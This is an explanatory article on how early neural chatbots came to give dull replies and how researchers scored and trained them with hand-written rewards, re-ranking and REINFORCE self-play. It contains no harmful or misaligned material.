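# Hand-Written Rewards for Training Neural Chit-Chat Bots

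## Why did early neural chatbots keep saying "I don't know"?

A chit-chat bot is a program that makes conversation for its own sake. It has no task such as booking a flight or searching a database, so nothing outside the conversation shows whether a reply is good. Around 2015, researchers began building these bots from neural networks trained on millions of lines of film dialogue and Twitter chat. The bots wrote fluent English, but they often answered "I don't know" no matter what a person typed.

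In 2016 a group at Stanford, Ohio State University and Microsoft Research tried to train a chatbot to stop giving dull replies like "I don't know". They wrote formulas that scored a reply for being easy to answer, for adding something new and for fitting what came before, and the bot practised on a copy of itself until its replies scored higher. A formula like this is a hand-written reward, meaning that researchers designed it rather than learning it from human ratings.

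### How the bots read and wrote

The bots were sequence-to-sequence models, neural networks that read one text (the message) and write another (the reply) word by word. The design came from machine translation. Vinyals and Le (2015) applied it to conversation almost unchanged in *A Neural Conversational Model*. They trained the model on 62 million sentences of film subtitles, treating each line as the reply to the line before.

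In the usual version, one half of the network takes in the message a word at a time and updates a long list of numbers after each word. By the end of the message, that list stands for the whole of it. The other half starts from the list and computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary (100,000 words in the subtitle bot) as the first word of the reply. The program picks a word and feeds it back in, the network computes probabilities for the second word, and so on until the program picks a special end marker. If x is the message and y the reply, the probability of the whole reply is the product of these steps:

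p(y|x) = p(first word | x) × p(second word | x, first word) × …

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the network to make this product as large as possible for the replies people gave in the data. In practice, it minimizes a loss summed over the words of each reply. Each word's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it. A word given probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one given probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss doesn't depend on whether a reply is interesting or whether anyone could answer it. Vinyals and Le acknowledged this, writing that their bot conversed well "despite optimizing the wrong objective function". People talk to exchange information over many turns, but the training only rewards a good guess at the next line. Their bot said it was a lawyer when a tester asked about its job, and a doctor when the tester asked what it did.

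A trained network supplies probabilities, but a search algorithm still has to find a reply. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10^50 possible ten-word strings, too many to check. Greedy search takes the most probable word at each step and never revises its choices. Beam search keeps a fixed number K of partial replies. At each step it extends each of them with every possible next word, keeps the K extensions with the highest total probability, and sets aside any finished replies. At the end it returns the most probable finished reply. A larger K usually finds a more probable reply, but not necessarily a better one.

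### Why the reply that fits everything wins

One early chatbot, trained on subtitles, found sensible answers but ranked them below "I don't know". *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) lists the scores of its candidate replies from a beam search with K = 200. For "How old are you?", the top reply was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79 per word, or a probability of roughly 45% per word. "Twenty-five" was much further down the list at −1.64, or roughly 19% per word.

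An invented example shows how this can happen even when the network has learned its data perfectly. Suppose people answer "What are you doing tonight?" in the following proportions. (The last two columns matter later.)

| Reply | Probability after this message | Probability over all messages | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | 6% | 5% | 1.2 |
| "Seeing my sister." | 2% | 0.02% | 100 |
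| "Watching the match." | 2% | 0.05% | 40 |
| 45 other specific replies | 2% each | 0.02% to 0.05% each | 40 to 100 |

Ninety-four people in a hundred give a specific reply, but they split among 47 different ones, so "I don't know" is three times as common as the next most common reply. A program that always returns the most probable reply will therefore say "I don't know" every time. People would give different specific replies to another message, such as "Who left the gate open?", but some would still say "I don't know".

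A dull reply can be rare in the data and still become common in the bot's output. In the film data that Li and colleagues used, 0.45% of sentences contained "I don't know". That sentence and three other stock phrases, including "Oh my god", made up 32% of the trained bot's replies.

### The objective, the data, the search or the model?

Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, collected the existing explanations and added one. The best-known explanation, held by Li and colleagues, blames the objective, because p(y|x) measures how well the reply follows from the message but not how well the message could be guessed from the reply. "Objective" here can mean either the quantity that training maximises or the rule that picks a reply afterwards. In the invented table, the problem came entirely from the rule, not from training.

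A second explanation is lack of variability. An ordinary sequence-to-sequence model has no source of randomness that would let it answer the same message in different ways. Some researchers added a random input to the network, but Jiang and de Rijke objected that the variety then comes from that input, while the network itself stays as dull as before. Li and colleagues had a similar objection to the simplest fix, drawing replies at random according to their probabilities. They preferred to find a proper objective rather than add noise to an inadequate one. That preference is a matter of taste as much as evidence, and the table gives some support to random drawing, which would produce a specific reply 94% of the time in that example.

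The remaining two explanations concern the network itself. One is that the message influences the reply too weakly. The other, Jiang and de Rijke's own, is that the network is over-confident. They plotted the probabilities behind some generic replies and found that the top word's probability kept growing as the reply went on, so that later words depended more on the words before them than on the message. They suggested penalising confident predictions or using label smoothing, which trains the network to leave a little probability for words other than the correct one. They had not yet tested either method on dull replies.

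That list leaves out the data and the search, both of which have experimental support. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, noted that a sentence has few correct translations, while a message has many acceptable replies. If that difference causes dullness, scrambling a translation system's training data should make its output dull too. They trained an English-to-German system on 5.8 million sentence pairs, then retrained it with a growing share of the German sentences shuffled among the English ones. Without shuffling, its output was 98.9% as long as the human translations. This fell to 96.6% with half the pairs shuffled, 92.6% with three quarters, and 74.0% with all of them, and the words became more common and less varied. Their chatbot, which used the same network design, wrote replies 81.3% as long as human ones.

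This is decent evidence that loosely matched data is enough to cause generic output. Chat data is somewhat different, though, because a second reply to a message can be as good as the first, whereas a shuffled translation is wrong. The effect was also modest until nearly all the pairs were scrambled.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, made the same case theoretically. They split the task of writing a reply into choosing its words and putting them in order. When a message has many valid replies, the best strategy for choosing words is to follow their frequency across all those replies, which favours words the replies share over words like "director" that occur in only one. Ordering the words then depends mostly on grammar and hardly on the message. The derivation relies on strong simplifications, including the assumption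 that a reply's words are independent of each other given the message, so it helps explain why bots tend towards dull replies but doesn't prove that they must produce them.

*Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (Kulikov and Miller, 2018) tested one trained bot, changing only how it searched for replies. People chatted with each version and rated the conversation from 1 to 4. After a correction for harsh and generous raters, greedy search scored 2.30, beam search 2.70 and human partners 3.37, so search clearly matters. But the candidates in beam search could be very similar, and in one printed example 12 of 15 began with "do you like animals?". The network also gave the humans' replies an average log-probability of −42.95, against −7.26 for the beam search replies. Log-probability falls as a reply gets longer, which accounts for some of that gap, but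 a better search for probable replies still leads away from what people say.

Their result also sits awkwardly beside that of Li and colleagues, whose greedy search gave more varied replies than their beam search. The settings differed a lot. Kulikov and Miller used a beam of 5 instead of 200, and their beam search, unlike the greedy one, came with a rule against repeating phrases. (The greedy bot told one partner "I love hiking, I love hiking, I love hiking".)

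Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020) tested the model explanation most directly, in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*. For each message in a bot's training data, they checked whether the bot assigned a higher probability to "I don't know" than to the reply it had been trained on. With a reasonable baseline, "I don't know" was more probable for 71.5% of the messages. Removing the vaguest lines from the training data lowered this to 62.1%, while tuning the training settings, including vocabulary size and label smoothing, lowered it to below 5%.

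That seems to favour the model explanation over the data explanation, though the measure partly reflects how well a network has memorised its training replies. When people rated replies to new messages on a five-point scale, tuning raised interestingness only from 2.6 to 2.7, while human replies got 4.0. Most plausibly, the data creates the split vote, the search for the most probable reply turns it into a dull answer, and poor training settings make the problem worse.

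### Scoring the reply against the message

Li and colleagues left the training alone and changed the rule for picking a reply. Their replacement is the mutual information score, which measures how much more often a message and a reply occur together than they would by chance:

log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Since p(x,y) equals p(y|x) p(x), the p(x) cancels and leaves

log p(y|x) − log p(y)

This is the logarithm of the last column in the invented table. "I don't know" is only 1.2 times as likely after this message as after any other, while "Seeing my sister" is 100 times as likely. To control how hard the score punishes common replies, Li and colleagues put a weight λ on the second term:

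log p(y|x) − λ log p(y)

With λ at 0 this is the old rule. In the table, any λ above about 0.2 puts the sister ahead.

The other form comes from Bayes' theorem, by which log p(y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x) − log p(x|y). Substituting this into the weighted score gives

(1 − λ) log p(y|x) + λ log p(x|y) − λ log p(x)

The last term is the same for every candidate reply, so it cannot affect the ranking and drops out:

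(1 − λ) log p(y|x) + λ log p(x|y)

Now a reply has to be probable given the message, and the message has to be probable given the reply. "I don't know" fails the second requirement because it gives almost no clue to what the message was. To compute p(x|y), the probability of the message given the reply, Li and colleagues trained a second network, the backward model, on the same pairs with message and reply swapped.

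The two forms are mathematically equivalent but behave differently in practice. The first can guide the search word by word, because p(y) splits into one factor per word just as p(y|x) does. But it penalizes fluent sentences as well as common ones, so the bot made grammatical mistakes, mostly towards the end of long replies. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest.

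The second form cannot guide the search because the backward model needs a whole reply to compute the probability of the message. Given only "I was", it would compute that probability from the fragment, and the next word could change the result completely. There are far too many possible replies to score them all, so beam search first collects a few hundred finished replies using the forward model alone, and the backward model then helps re-rank them. This works only if the list already contains a good reply.

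Li and colleagues tested both forms on Twitter conversations and film dialogue. They reported BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a reply shares with replies people wrote, and two measures of variety that later papers adopted. Distinct-1 is the number of different words in the bot's output divided by the total number of words, and distinct-2 is the same for word pairs.

| Data and rule for picking a reply | BLEU | distinct-1 | distinct-2 |
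|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, most probable reply | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Twitter, penalty on common replies | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
| Twitter, re-ranking with backward model | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 |
| Film, most probable reply | 1.28 | 0.0056 | 0.0136 |
| Film, penalty on common replies | 1.74 | 0.0184 | 0.066 |
| Film, re-ranking with backward model | 1.44 | 0.0103 | 0.0303 |

Re-ranking came first on Twitter and second on film dialogue. Li and colleagues attributed the film result to the bot's candidate replies, which were so conservative that re-ranking had little to promote. In the dissertation *Teaching Machines to Converse*, Li (2020) adds that candidates in a beam often differ only in punctuation or a word ending, and proposes a modified beam search that penalizes candidates that extend the same partial reply.

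Five judges compared each pair of replies to 1,000 Twitter messages. Re-ranking beat the ordinary bot by an average of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14). It also beat an older phrase-based translation system by 0.29, even though that system's output was more varied (distinct-2 of 0.351), so the judges weren't choosing on variety alone. But the judges had been told to prefer the more specific reply, which is what the re-ranking score favours. In separate ratings without that instruction, the re-ranked replies averaged 3.84 out of 5, but there was no rating of the ordinary bot for comparison. The improvement was probably real, but this test doesn't show how much of it an ordinary reader would have noticed.

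The benefit of re-ranking also did not carry over to every later bot. In *SMRT Chatbots*, Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020) re-ranked 100 candidate replies from a stronger network, a Transformer (the design that later large language models use), trained on everyday English dialogues. Distinct-2 fell from 11.6% to 10.1%, and automatic quality scores fell slightly. They did not ask people to compare the bot with and without re-ranking.

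### What re-ranking left unsolved

Even where re-ranking helped, it chose replies one turn at a time. A reply could fit the last message very well but leave the other speaker with nothing to say, and no term in the score measured that effect.

The second fault was repetition, which appeared when two bots talked to each other. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, started a conversation between two copies of the re-ranked bot with the line "Where are you going?" The second bot said it was going to the restroom, the first said "See you later", the second said "See you later", and they kept repeating it. In another conversation, one bot kept saying that it didn't know what the other was talking about, and the other kept replying "You don't know what you are saying". The mutual information score doesn't prevent these loops and may even make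 them more likely, since a farewell is a likely reply to a farewell and also makes it easy to guess that the previous message was one.

The 2016 group used reinforcement learning to account for a reply's effects several turns later. In this approach, the chatbot is a policy, a rule that gives each possible reply a probability in each situation. Each reply received a score, called a reward, and training adjusted the policy to make the total reward over a conversation as large as possible.

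## What did the hand-written rewards measure, and how were they computed?

Li and colleagues' 2016 reward was a weighted sum of three scores, called ease of answering, information flow and semantic coherence. The bot received the total at the end of each reply, so the score applied to the whole reply, not to individual words.

In the formulas, x is the message one copy of the bot has just received, z is that copy's previous turn, and y is its reply. The turns z and x are the only history the bot has when it writes y. All logarithms are natural.

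The probabilities in the formulas come from a forward and a backward network, as in the re-ranking work. Li and colleagues trained both beforehand, by maximum likelihood, on roughly 80 million pairs from film subtitles, and kept them fixed while training the policy. If the policy supplied these probabilities, training could raise the ease-of-answering score by making the policy less likely to write certain dull phrases, even if its replies became no easier to answer.

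### Ease of answering

A turn in a conversation limits what the other person can sensibly say next. In *Opening up Closings*, a 1973 article that Li and colleagues cited, the sociologists Schegloff and Sacks described the clearest cases as adjacency pairs, such as a question and its answer, a greeting and a greeting back, or an offer and its acceptance or refusal. Once someone has recognisably given the first half of a pair, they should stop, and another speaker should give the matching second half. So a speaker who wants to hear from someone else on a subject can ask a question about it.

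In *Obligations and Options in Dialogue*, Allwood (1994) described almost every turn as having a backward part, which responds to what came before, and a forward part, which sets up the next turn. A question puts the listener under some obligation to respond. On this account, "I don't know" is a good response because it reports that the listener can't supply the answer, but it has no forward part. In one of Allwood's examples with both parts, a user asks a directory service about Korean restaurants, and the service answers that it has none listed in Göteborg and asks whether the user would like another kind. When asked "How old are you?", the trained bot replied "I'm 16. Why are you asking?", which also has both parts. Li and colleagues also pointed to improvised comedy, where performers follow the "Yes, and" rule by accepting what a partner has said and adding to it.

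Linguists call this effect on later turns the forward-looking function of an utterance. Core (1997), in *Forward Looking Function*, part of a draft manual for labelling dialogues, let annotators read ahead to see how the listener responded before they chose a label. Li and colleagues used a prediction instead. They wrote down eight dull replies that sequence-to-sequence bots often give, including "I have no idea" and "I don't know what you are talking about", and had the forward network estimate how likely each was to come next:

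r₁ = −(1/8) × Σ (1/N_s) log p(s|y)

Here s is one of the eight dull replies, N_s is the number of words in it, and p(s|y) is the probability of s as an answer to the bot's reply y. The sum runs over all eight.

In an invented example, the forward network gives the four words of "I have no idea" probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Their logarithms add up to −3.61, or −0.90 per word. The formula calculates this per-word figure for each of the eight dull replies, averages the results and reverses the sign. A final score of 0.8 means the dull replies have a typical probability of 45% per word, and a score of 2.5 means about 8%. Dividing by N_s, the number of words in the reply, stops longer replies from dominating the average.

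The formula uses the forward network's main fault, its tendency to produce dull answers, to score replies. The more likely the network is to follow a reply with a dull answer, the lower that reply's score.

This is a rather indirect measure of ease. A high score means that eight phrases are unlikely to come next, but the next speaker may still have nothing to say. The formula also leaves out the turns before the reply. And the score depends on what the network tends to generate, which can differ from what a person would find easy to answer. Almost anyone can answer "How old are you?", but with the subtitle bot from the re-ranking experiments, that question would score only 0.79 on the phrase "I don't know" alone.

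The eight phrases can't cover every dull reply. In lecture slides from the same year, *Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li (2016) rejected blocking dull replies with rules, because "I don't know" can end in any number of full stops or exclamation marks, and there is always another paraphrase, such as "I don't have the foggiest idea". The reward avoids part of this problem because it uses the list to check how likely the phrases are, not to match text. Li and colleagues argued that the network represents many dull replies in similar ways, so a turn that makes the listed ones unlikely should make the others unlikely too. This is plausible, but they didn't report testing it.

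### Information flow

A reply can be easy to answer and still repeat what the same speaker said a moment ago. Li and colleagues wanted each speaker to contribute something new at every turn, so they compared the reply y with that speaker's previous turn z. The encoder, the half of a network that reads text, turns each of them into a list of numbers, h_z and h_y. The intended score is

r₂ = −log cos(h_z, h_y)

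where

cos(h_z, h_y) = (h_z · h_y) / (‖h_z‖ ‖h_y‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. If each list is treated as an arrow in space, the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. This fraction, the cosine similarity, is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. An exact repeat has a similarity of 1 and scores 0. The score rises as similarity falls, reaching 0.11 at a similarity of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.1.

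Because the formula compares encoder vectors rather than words, a close paraphrase should score nearly as badly as a verbatim repeat. How well this works depends on the encoder. Li and colleagues didn't specify whether they used the fixed network's encoder or the policy's. If they used the policy's, the same two sentences could get a different score later in training.

The formula they printed contains "cos" twice, so it takes the cosine of the cosine similarity. Read literally, it would do the opposite of what they wanted. Two identical turns would score 0.62, and two turns whose vectors are at right angles would score 0. This is almost certainly a typesetting error, but *Teaching Machines to Converse* and *Improving a sequence-to-sequence nlp model using a reinforcement learning policy algorithm* (2022) both repeat it. The 2022 paper adds that higher similarity gives a lower reward, which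 is true only without the extra "cos".

Even the corrected formula is undefined when the similarity between two turns is below zero, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. The score also grows without limit as the similarity falls towards zero. A working program needs a rule for these cases, such as a minimum similarity, but Li and colleagues didn't describe one.

### Semantic coherence

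A bot could do well on both of these scores by asking a question that has nothing to do with the conversation, and perhaps even with a string of words that isn't a sentence. Li and colleagues added the coherence score to prevent high rewards for replies like these. It is a version of the mutual information score from their earlier re-ranking work:

r₃ = (1/N_y) log p(y|z, x) + (1/N_x) log p(x|y)

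N_y and N_x are the numbers of words in the reply and in the message. The left-hand part comes from the forward network and is high when each word of the reply is probable given the last two turns and the words already written. It is low for ungrammatical replies, because some of their words are improbable after the preceding ones, and for fluent replies on an unrelated subject. The right-hand part comes from the backward network and is high when the message is easy to guess from the reply.

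Without the division by length, a long reply would tend to score lower than a short one no matter how well it fit, and after a long message the backward part would far outweigh the forward part.

The forward part is the same kind of quantity that made the bots dull, so the backward part and the ease-of-answering score have to outweigh it.

### Adding up the scores

The total reward is

r = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

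Li and colleagues gave no reason for these weights, which add up to 1. A reply that loses 1 point on coherence has to gain 2 points on ease of answering or information flow to keep the same total reward. Each score's influence on the ranking also depends on how much it varies between replies, so a score that varies widely can affect the ranking more than one that barely varies, even if its weight is smaller.

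Suppose one copy of the bot has said "I don't know you", and the other asks "How old are you?" The table scores three possible replies. All three come from conversations that Li and colleagues printed, but the numbers are invented.

| | "I'm 16." | "I'm 16. Why are you asking?" | "I don't know what you are talking about." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of answering, r₁ | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Similarity to "I don't know you" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
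| Information flow, r₂ | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Coherence, forward part | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Coherence, backward part | −1.8 | −1.4 | −2.8 |
| Coherence, r₃ | −2.8 | −2.6 | −3.5 |
| **Total reward** | **−0.90** | **−0.50** | **−1.52** |

For "I'm 16." the sum is 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 0.51 + 0.5 × (−2.8) ≈ −0.90. The totals are negative because the coherence score, a sum of log probabilities, is never above zero. Only the differences between replies matter, so the negative totals do no harm.

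In this example, r₁, r₂ and r₃ all rank the replies in the same order, so changing the weights would change only the gaps between scores, as long as the weights stayed positive. "I'm 16. Why are you asking?" scores 0.40 higher than "I'm 16." Ease of answering contributes 0.25 of that difference, because the added question gives the other speaker something to respond to. Coherence contributes 0.10 and information flow 0.05.

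Coherence matters most for the dull reply, "I don't know what you are talking about." That reply scores just over 0.6 lower than "I'm 16.", and coherence accounts for 0.35 of the gap. The dull reply has the best forward score of the three but does worse on the backward one.

### Why one score wasn't enough

The scores rank the replies differently once the candidates include one that is off the subject. Suppose the bot answers "How old are you?" with "Whose boat is that?" The other speaker can easily respond to this, and it's nothing like the bot's previous turn. Using invented numbers, say it scores 3.0 for ease of answering and has a similarity of 0.2 to that previous turn, which gives an information flow score of 1.61. With those two scores alone, at their usual weights, it would get 1.15 and beat "I'm 16. Why are you asking?", which would get 0.80. But the boat question is improbable after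 a question about age, and nobody could guess the age question from it. With a coherence score of −6.0, its total falls to −1.85, below even the dull reply.

The coherence reward isn't enough by itself either, because a loop like the re-ranked bots' "See you later" scores well on both parts of it. A farewell may also score well on ease of answering, even though it can end the conversation, because it is the first half of an adjacency pair and calls for another farewell. Schegloff and Sacks explained that people exchange goodbyes to stop talking without either of them seeming to fall silent.

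Only information flow counts against the repeated farewell, and its effect is small. An exact repeat scores 0 and a reply with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.69, a difference of 0.17 after weighting. If ease of answering is equal, a repeat that scores 0.4 higher on coherence still gets the higher total reward.

Li and colleagues acknowledged that their reward involves a trade-off between staying relevant and avoiding repetition. People face a similar demand in conversation, where, as Allwood noted, each new utterance is connected to what came before but also adds something new. In a weighted sum, a gain on one side offsets a loss on the other at the same rate in every conversation. A person would presumably vary the rate, for example by repeating an answer only for someone who hadn't heard it.

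Li's lecture slides list two other formulas that the final reward leaves out. One would measure how informative a reply is by tf-idf, a standard score that gives more weight to words that are rare across a collection of texts. The other would count how many turns pass before one of the bots gives a dull reply. That count would come from the simulated conversation, whereas the ease-of-answering formula uses the forward network's estimate for a single turn.

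Li and colleagues considered their three scores incomplete. They wrote that a manually defined reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation", and that ideally people would supply the rewards. *Teaching Machines to Converse* notes, however, that human feedback is costly and hard to collect at scale. The formulas needed only the networks' probabilities and vectors, so a program could score every reply in a simulated conversation without human feedback.

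## How was a chatbot trained by talking to a copy of itself?

Li and colleagues trained the bot in three stages, with each later stage starting from the network the previous one produced. The first stage was ordinary maximum-likelihood training on film subtitles. The second rewarded replies to single messages, using the mutual information score alone. The third used the full reward and trained the bot on conversations between two copies of itself. The plan followed AlphaGo, a program that learned Go from human games before it improved by playing against itself.

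### Starting from a bot that can already talk

In the first stage, the network learned to predict each subtitle line from the two lines before it. Subtitle files don't mark who is speaking, as *Teaching Machines to Converse* notes, so some of these "replies" came from the same character as the line before, or from a different scene.

Reinforcement learning needs a start like this because it can only reward what the bot produces. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) tried starting from random weights on summarization, translation and image captioning, but the training never converged in a reasonable time. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, an untrained network is in effect choosing among all of them at every step, whereas a good trained one was choosing among roughly 50.

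Li and colleagues preferred policy-gradient methods to Q-learning because policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of replies directly and could therefore start from the first-stage weights unchanged. In Q-learning, a network estimates the total future reward of each possible action, and the program normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Those estimates can differ by orders of magnitude from the outputs of a network trained on likelihood, so the first-stage weights would have been a poor starting point.

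During this training the bot has to draw its replies at random, according to their probabilities. If it always gave the most probable reply, a small change to the weights would usually leave the reply the same and occasionally switch it to a different one, so training would have no gradient to follow.

### Rewarding single replies

Li and colleagues added a second stage before simulated conversation because the bot was still dull. If most of its replies are versions of "I don't know", there are few other replies to reward. Re-ranking had left the network unchanged, so in this stage they trained it to give high-scoring replies a higher probability. The bot generated candidate replies to each message, and the fixed forward and backward networks were used to compute each reply's mutual information score, the same quantity as the coherence score r₃.

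The training method was REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. It tries to increase the expected reward, which is the average reward of the bot's replies to a message x, weighted by how often the bot gives them:

J = Σ p(y|x) r(y)

The sum runs over every possible reply y. To increase J, training needs its gradient, written ∇J, which lists how fast J changes as each weight in the network changes. The reward comes from fixed networks, so only the probabilities depend on the weights:

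∇J = Σ r(y) ∇p(y|x)

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible replies. Sampling doesn't help yet either, since the sum isn't an average over the bot's own replies. The likelihood-ratio step turns it into one. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p / p, so ∇p = p ∇log p, and substituting this gives

∇J = Σ p(y|x) r(y) ∇log p(y|x)

Each term is now multiplied by the probability p(y|x), so the sum is the average of r(y) ∇log p(y|x) over replies the bot generates. A program can therefore sample a few replies, compute this product for each, and move the weights a small step in the direction of the products' average.

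Maximum-likelihood training also follows ∇log p(y|x), but with a person's reply as y. In REINFORCE, y is the bot's own reply, and the reward sets the size and direction of the step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the method as "reward-weighted maximum likelihood".

### What the baseline does

A sampled estimate is right on average, but any single one can be far off. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b, a guess at the reward the bot would normally earn for this message:

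∇J ≈ (r(y) − b) ∇log p(y|x)

If b doesn't depend on the reply, subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged. Its total contribution is b Σ p ∇log p, which equals b Σ ∇p. The probabilities of all replies always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method in this form and proved that its average update never points towards a lower expected reward. The name REINFORCE stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". The factor is the step size, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus the baseline, and the eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability.

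To illustrate one update with an invented example, suppose the bot can give only three replies to "How old are you?" and has one adjustable score for each. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The bot samples two replies, whose coherence scores in the earlier table are −2.6 and −3.5. The baseline, or expected coherence score, is −3.0, so the first reply scored 0.4 above it and the second 0.5 below.

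For a sampled reply with probability p, REINFORCE changes that reply's score by (r − b)(1 − p). It changes the score of every other reply by −(r − b) times that reply's own probability. With a step size of 1, much larger than anyone would use in practice, the probabilities change as follows.

| Reply | Reward | Before | After, with baseline | After, without baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm 16. Why are you asking?" (sampled) | −2.6 | 10% | 17% | 0.3% |
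| "I don't know what you are talking about." (sampled) | −3.5 | 50% | 36% | 6% |
| "I'm 16." (not sampled) | none | 40% | 47% | 93% |

With the baseline, the better reply becomes more probable and the dull one becomes less probable. "I'm 16." also becomes slightly more probable, because it takes up some of the probability the dull reply lost.

Without the baseline, both sampled replies have negative rewards, so the update lowers the probability of both. The probability of "I'm 16." jumps to 93% only because the bot didn't happen to sample it. Over many small updates this effect would average out, since the bot would sample "I'm 16." too and the update would then lower its probability, but learning would be slow and erratic.

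Some messages lead to low rewards whatever the bot replies. A constant baseline would help but can't adjust for this, so Li and colleagues trained an additional network to predict the reward. They cited *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015), which trained networks on simple tasks such as copying and reversing strings. Zaremba and Sutskever found it important for the baseline network to read the whole input first, so that it could recognise an unusually hard example and predict a low reward.

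The baseline network that Li and colleagues described took both the message and the generated reply as input, but Williams's proof requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the reply. If such a network learned to predict the reward perfectly, r − b would be zero for every reply and the bot would learn nothing. A rough predictor would do less harm, but it could still bias the updates. In their next paper, *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017), Li, Monroe and colleagues used a baseline network that took only the conversation before the reply as input.

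Baselines are still standard in reinforcement learning for large language models. For example, *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) replaces the extra network with an average of the rewards, weighted by output length.

### Handing over the reply a few words at a time

In the second stage, Li and colleagues used the maximum-likelihood loss on the first L words of each reply and REINFORCE on the rest, then gradually reduced L to zero so that REINFORCE covered the whole reply. This is a curriculum, a training schedule that moves from easier problems to harder ones. At the start, the bot only had to finish a reply that a person had begun, so its samples stayed close to sensible English.

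The schedule came from Ranzato and colleagues, who typically handed over two or three more words at each step. They found that mixing the two losses without this gradual handover wasn't enough to get training started from random weights. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) reports that the method was very sensitive to the schedule and to settings such as the learning rate. Li and colleagues gave no figures for their schedule, so this stage is hard to reproduce exactly.

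Ranzato and colleagues' results also show that this kind of training can improve the score it optimizes while lowering a closely related one. They used REINFORCE to train a summarizer on ROUGE, a measure of how much its text overlaps with a human summary, and its ROUGE score rose from 13.01 to 16.22. But its BLEU score was 5.80, against 8.16 for the summarizer that had only maximum-likelihood training.

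### Two copies in conversation

The third stage started with the weights from the second and used the full reward. Each simulated conversation went as follows:

1. The program took a message from the subtitle data and gave it to the first copy of the bot.
2. The first copy encoded the message and generated a reply.
3. The second copy encoded the message and that reply together and generated an answer.
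4. The first copy received the answer along with its own previous reply, and the two continued to take turns.

In reinforcement learning, the state is the information available when choosing an action. Here it was only the last two turns of the conversation. Li and colleagues reported in 2017 that more than two turns of context improved sequence-to-sequence models very little. Two turns are therefore a reasonable choice for predicting the next line, but they aren't enough for a bot to detect that it is repeating a question from four turns ago.

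The program generated five candidate replies at each step. If it followed up every candidate, two turns would produce 25 conversations and five turns would produce 3,125. Li and colleagues therefore used a second curriculum, starting with conversations of two turns and increasing the length to at most five. They acknowledged that they could explore only a very small number of candidates and turns.

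They also filtered the opening messages, because an opener such as "why?" gives the bot little to respond to. From 10 million subtitle messages, they kept the 0.8 million least likely to draw the reply "I don't know what you are talking about". This applies the ease-of-answering idea to the message instead of the reply, using a single dull phrase. The filter gave the bot better openers to practise on, but people who chat with a bot don't filter their messages this way. The bot got no practice at starting from the other 92%, which included the messages most likely to draw dull replies.

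The quantity to maximize was now the expected sum of the rewards over the whole conversation. With s_i for the state at turn i, y_i for the reply and T for the number of turns, the printed update is

∇J ≈ Σ_i ∇log p(y_i|s_i) × (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T)

Here r_1, r_2 and so on are the full rewards at successive turns, not the three component scores of the previous section.

The sum in brackets lets training account for later turns. Suppose one reply earns −0.5 but leads to two dull turns at −1.5 each, while another earns −0.7 and leads to two livelier turns at −0.8 each. The totals are −3.5 and −2.3, so training favours the second reply, whereas re-ranking would have chosen the first because it scored higher by itself.

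The formula is noisier than necessary because it multiplies every reply by the reward of the whole conversation, including earlier turns that the reply can't affect. Zaremba and Sutskever showed that dropping the earlier rewards reduces the noise without changing the average update. The formula also has no baseline, although Li and colleagues included one in the formula for the second stage. They may have simplified the printed version, but a program that followed it literally would have the problem shown in the last column of the table above.

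### One reward for many words

The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, and REINFORCE multiplies that sum by one number. Every word in the reply therefore gets the same push up or down, whether or not it contributed to the reward. Working out which choices led to a reward is called the credit-assignment problem.

In a 2017 example from Li and colleagues, a person asked "what's your name" answers "I am John", while the bot answers "I don't know". The bot's reply gets a low reward, so REINFORCE makes all three of its words less probable, even though "I" was a fine way to start and only the words after it were wrong. Good replies that begin with "I" make that word more probable again, which reduces the problem, but this takes many samples.

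Simulated conversation makes the problem worse. In a five-turn conversation with eight words per turn, the formula above applies one total reward to all 40 words. If the third turn was dull and the others were good, the dull words get the same credit as the rest. Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, identified this as a main difficulty with earlier chatbot training, which used a reward for several turns of conversation to adjust the probabilities of individual words.

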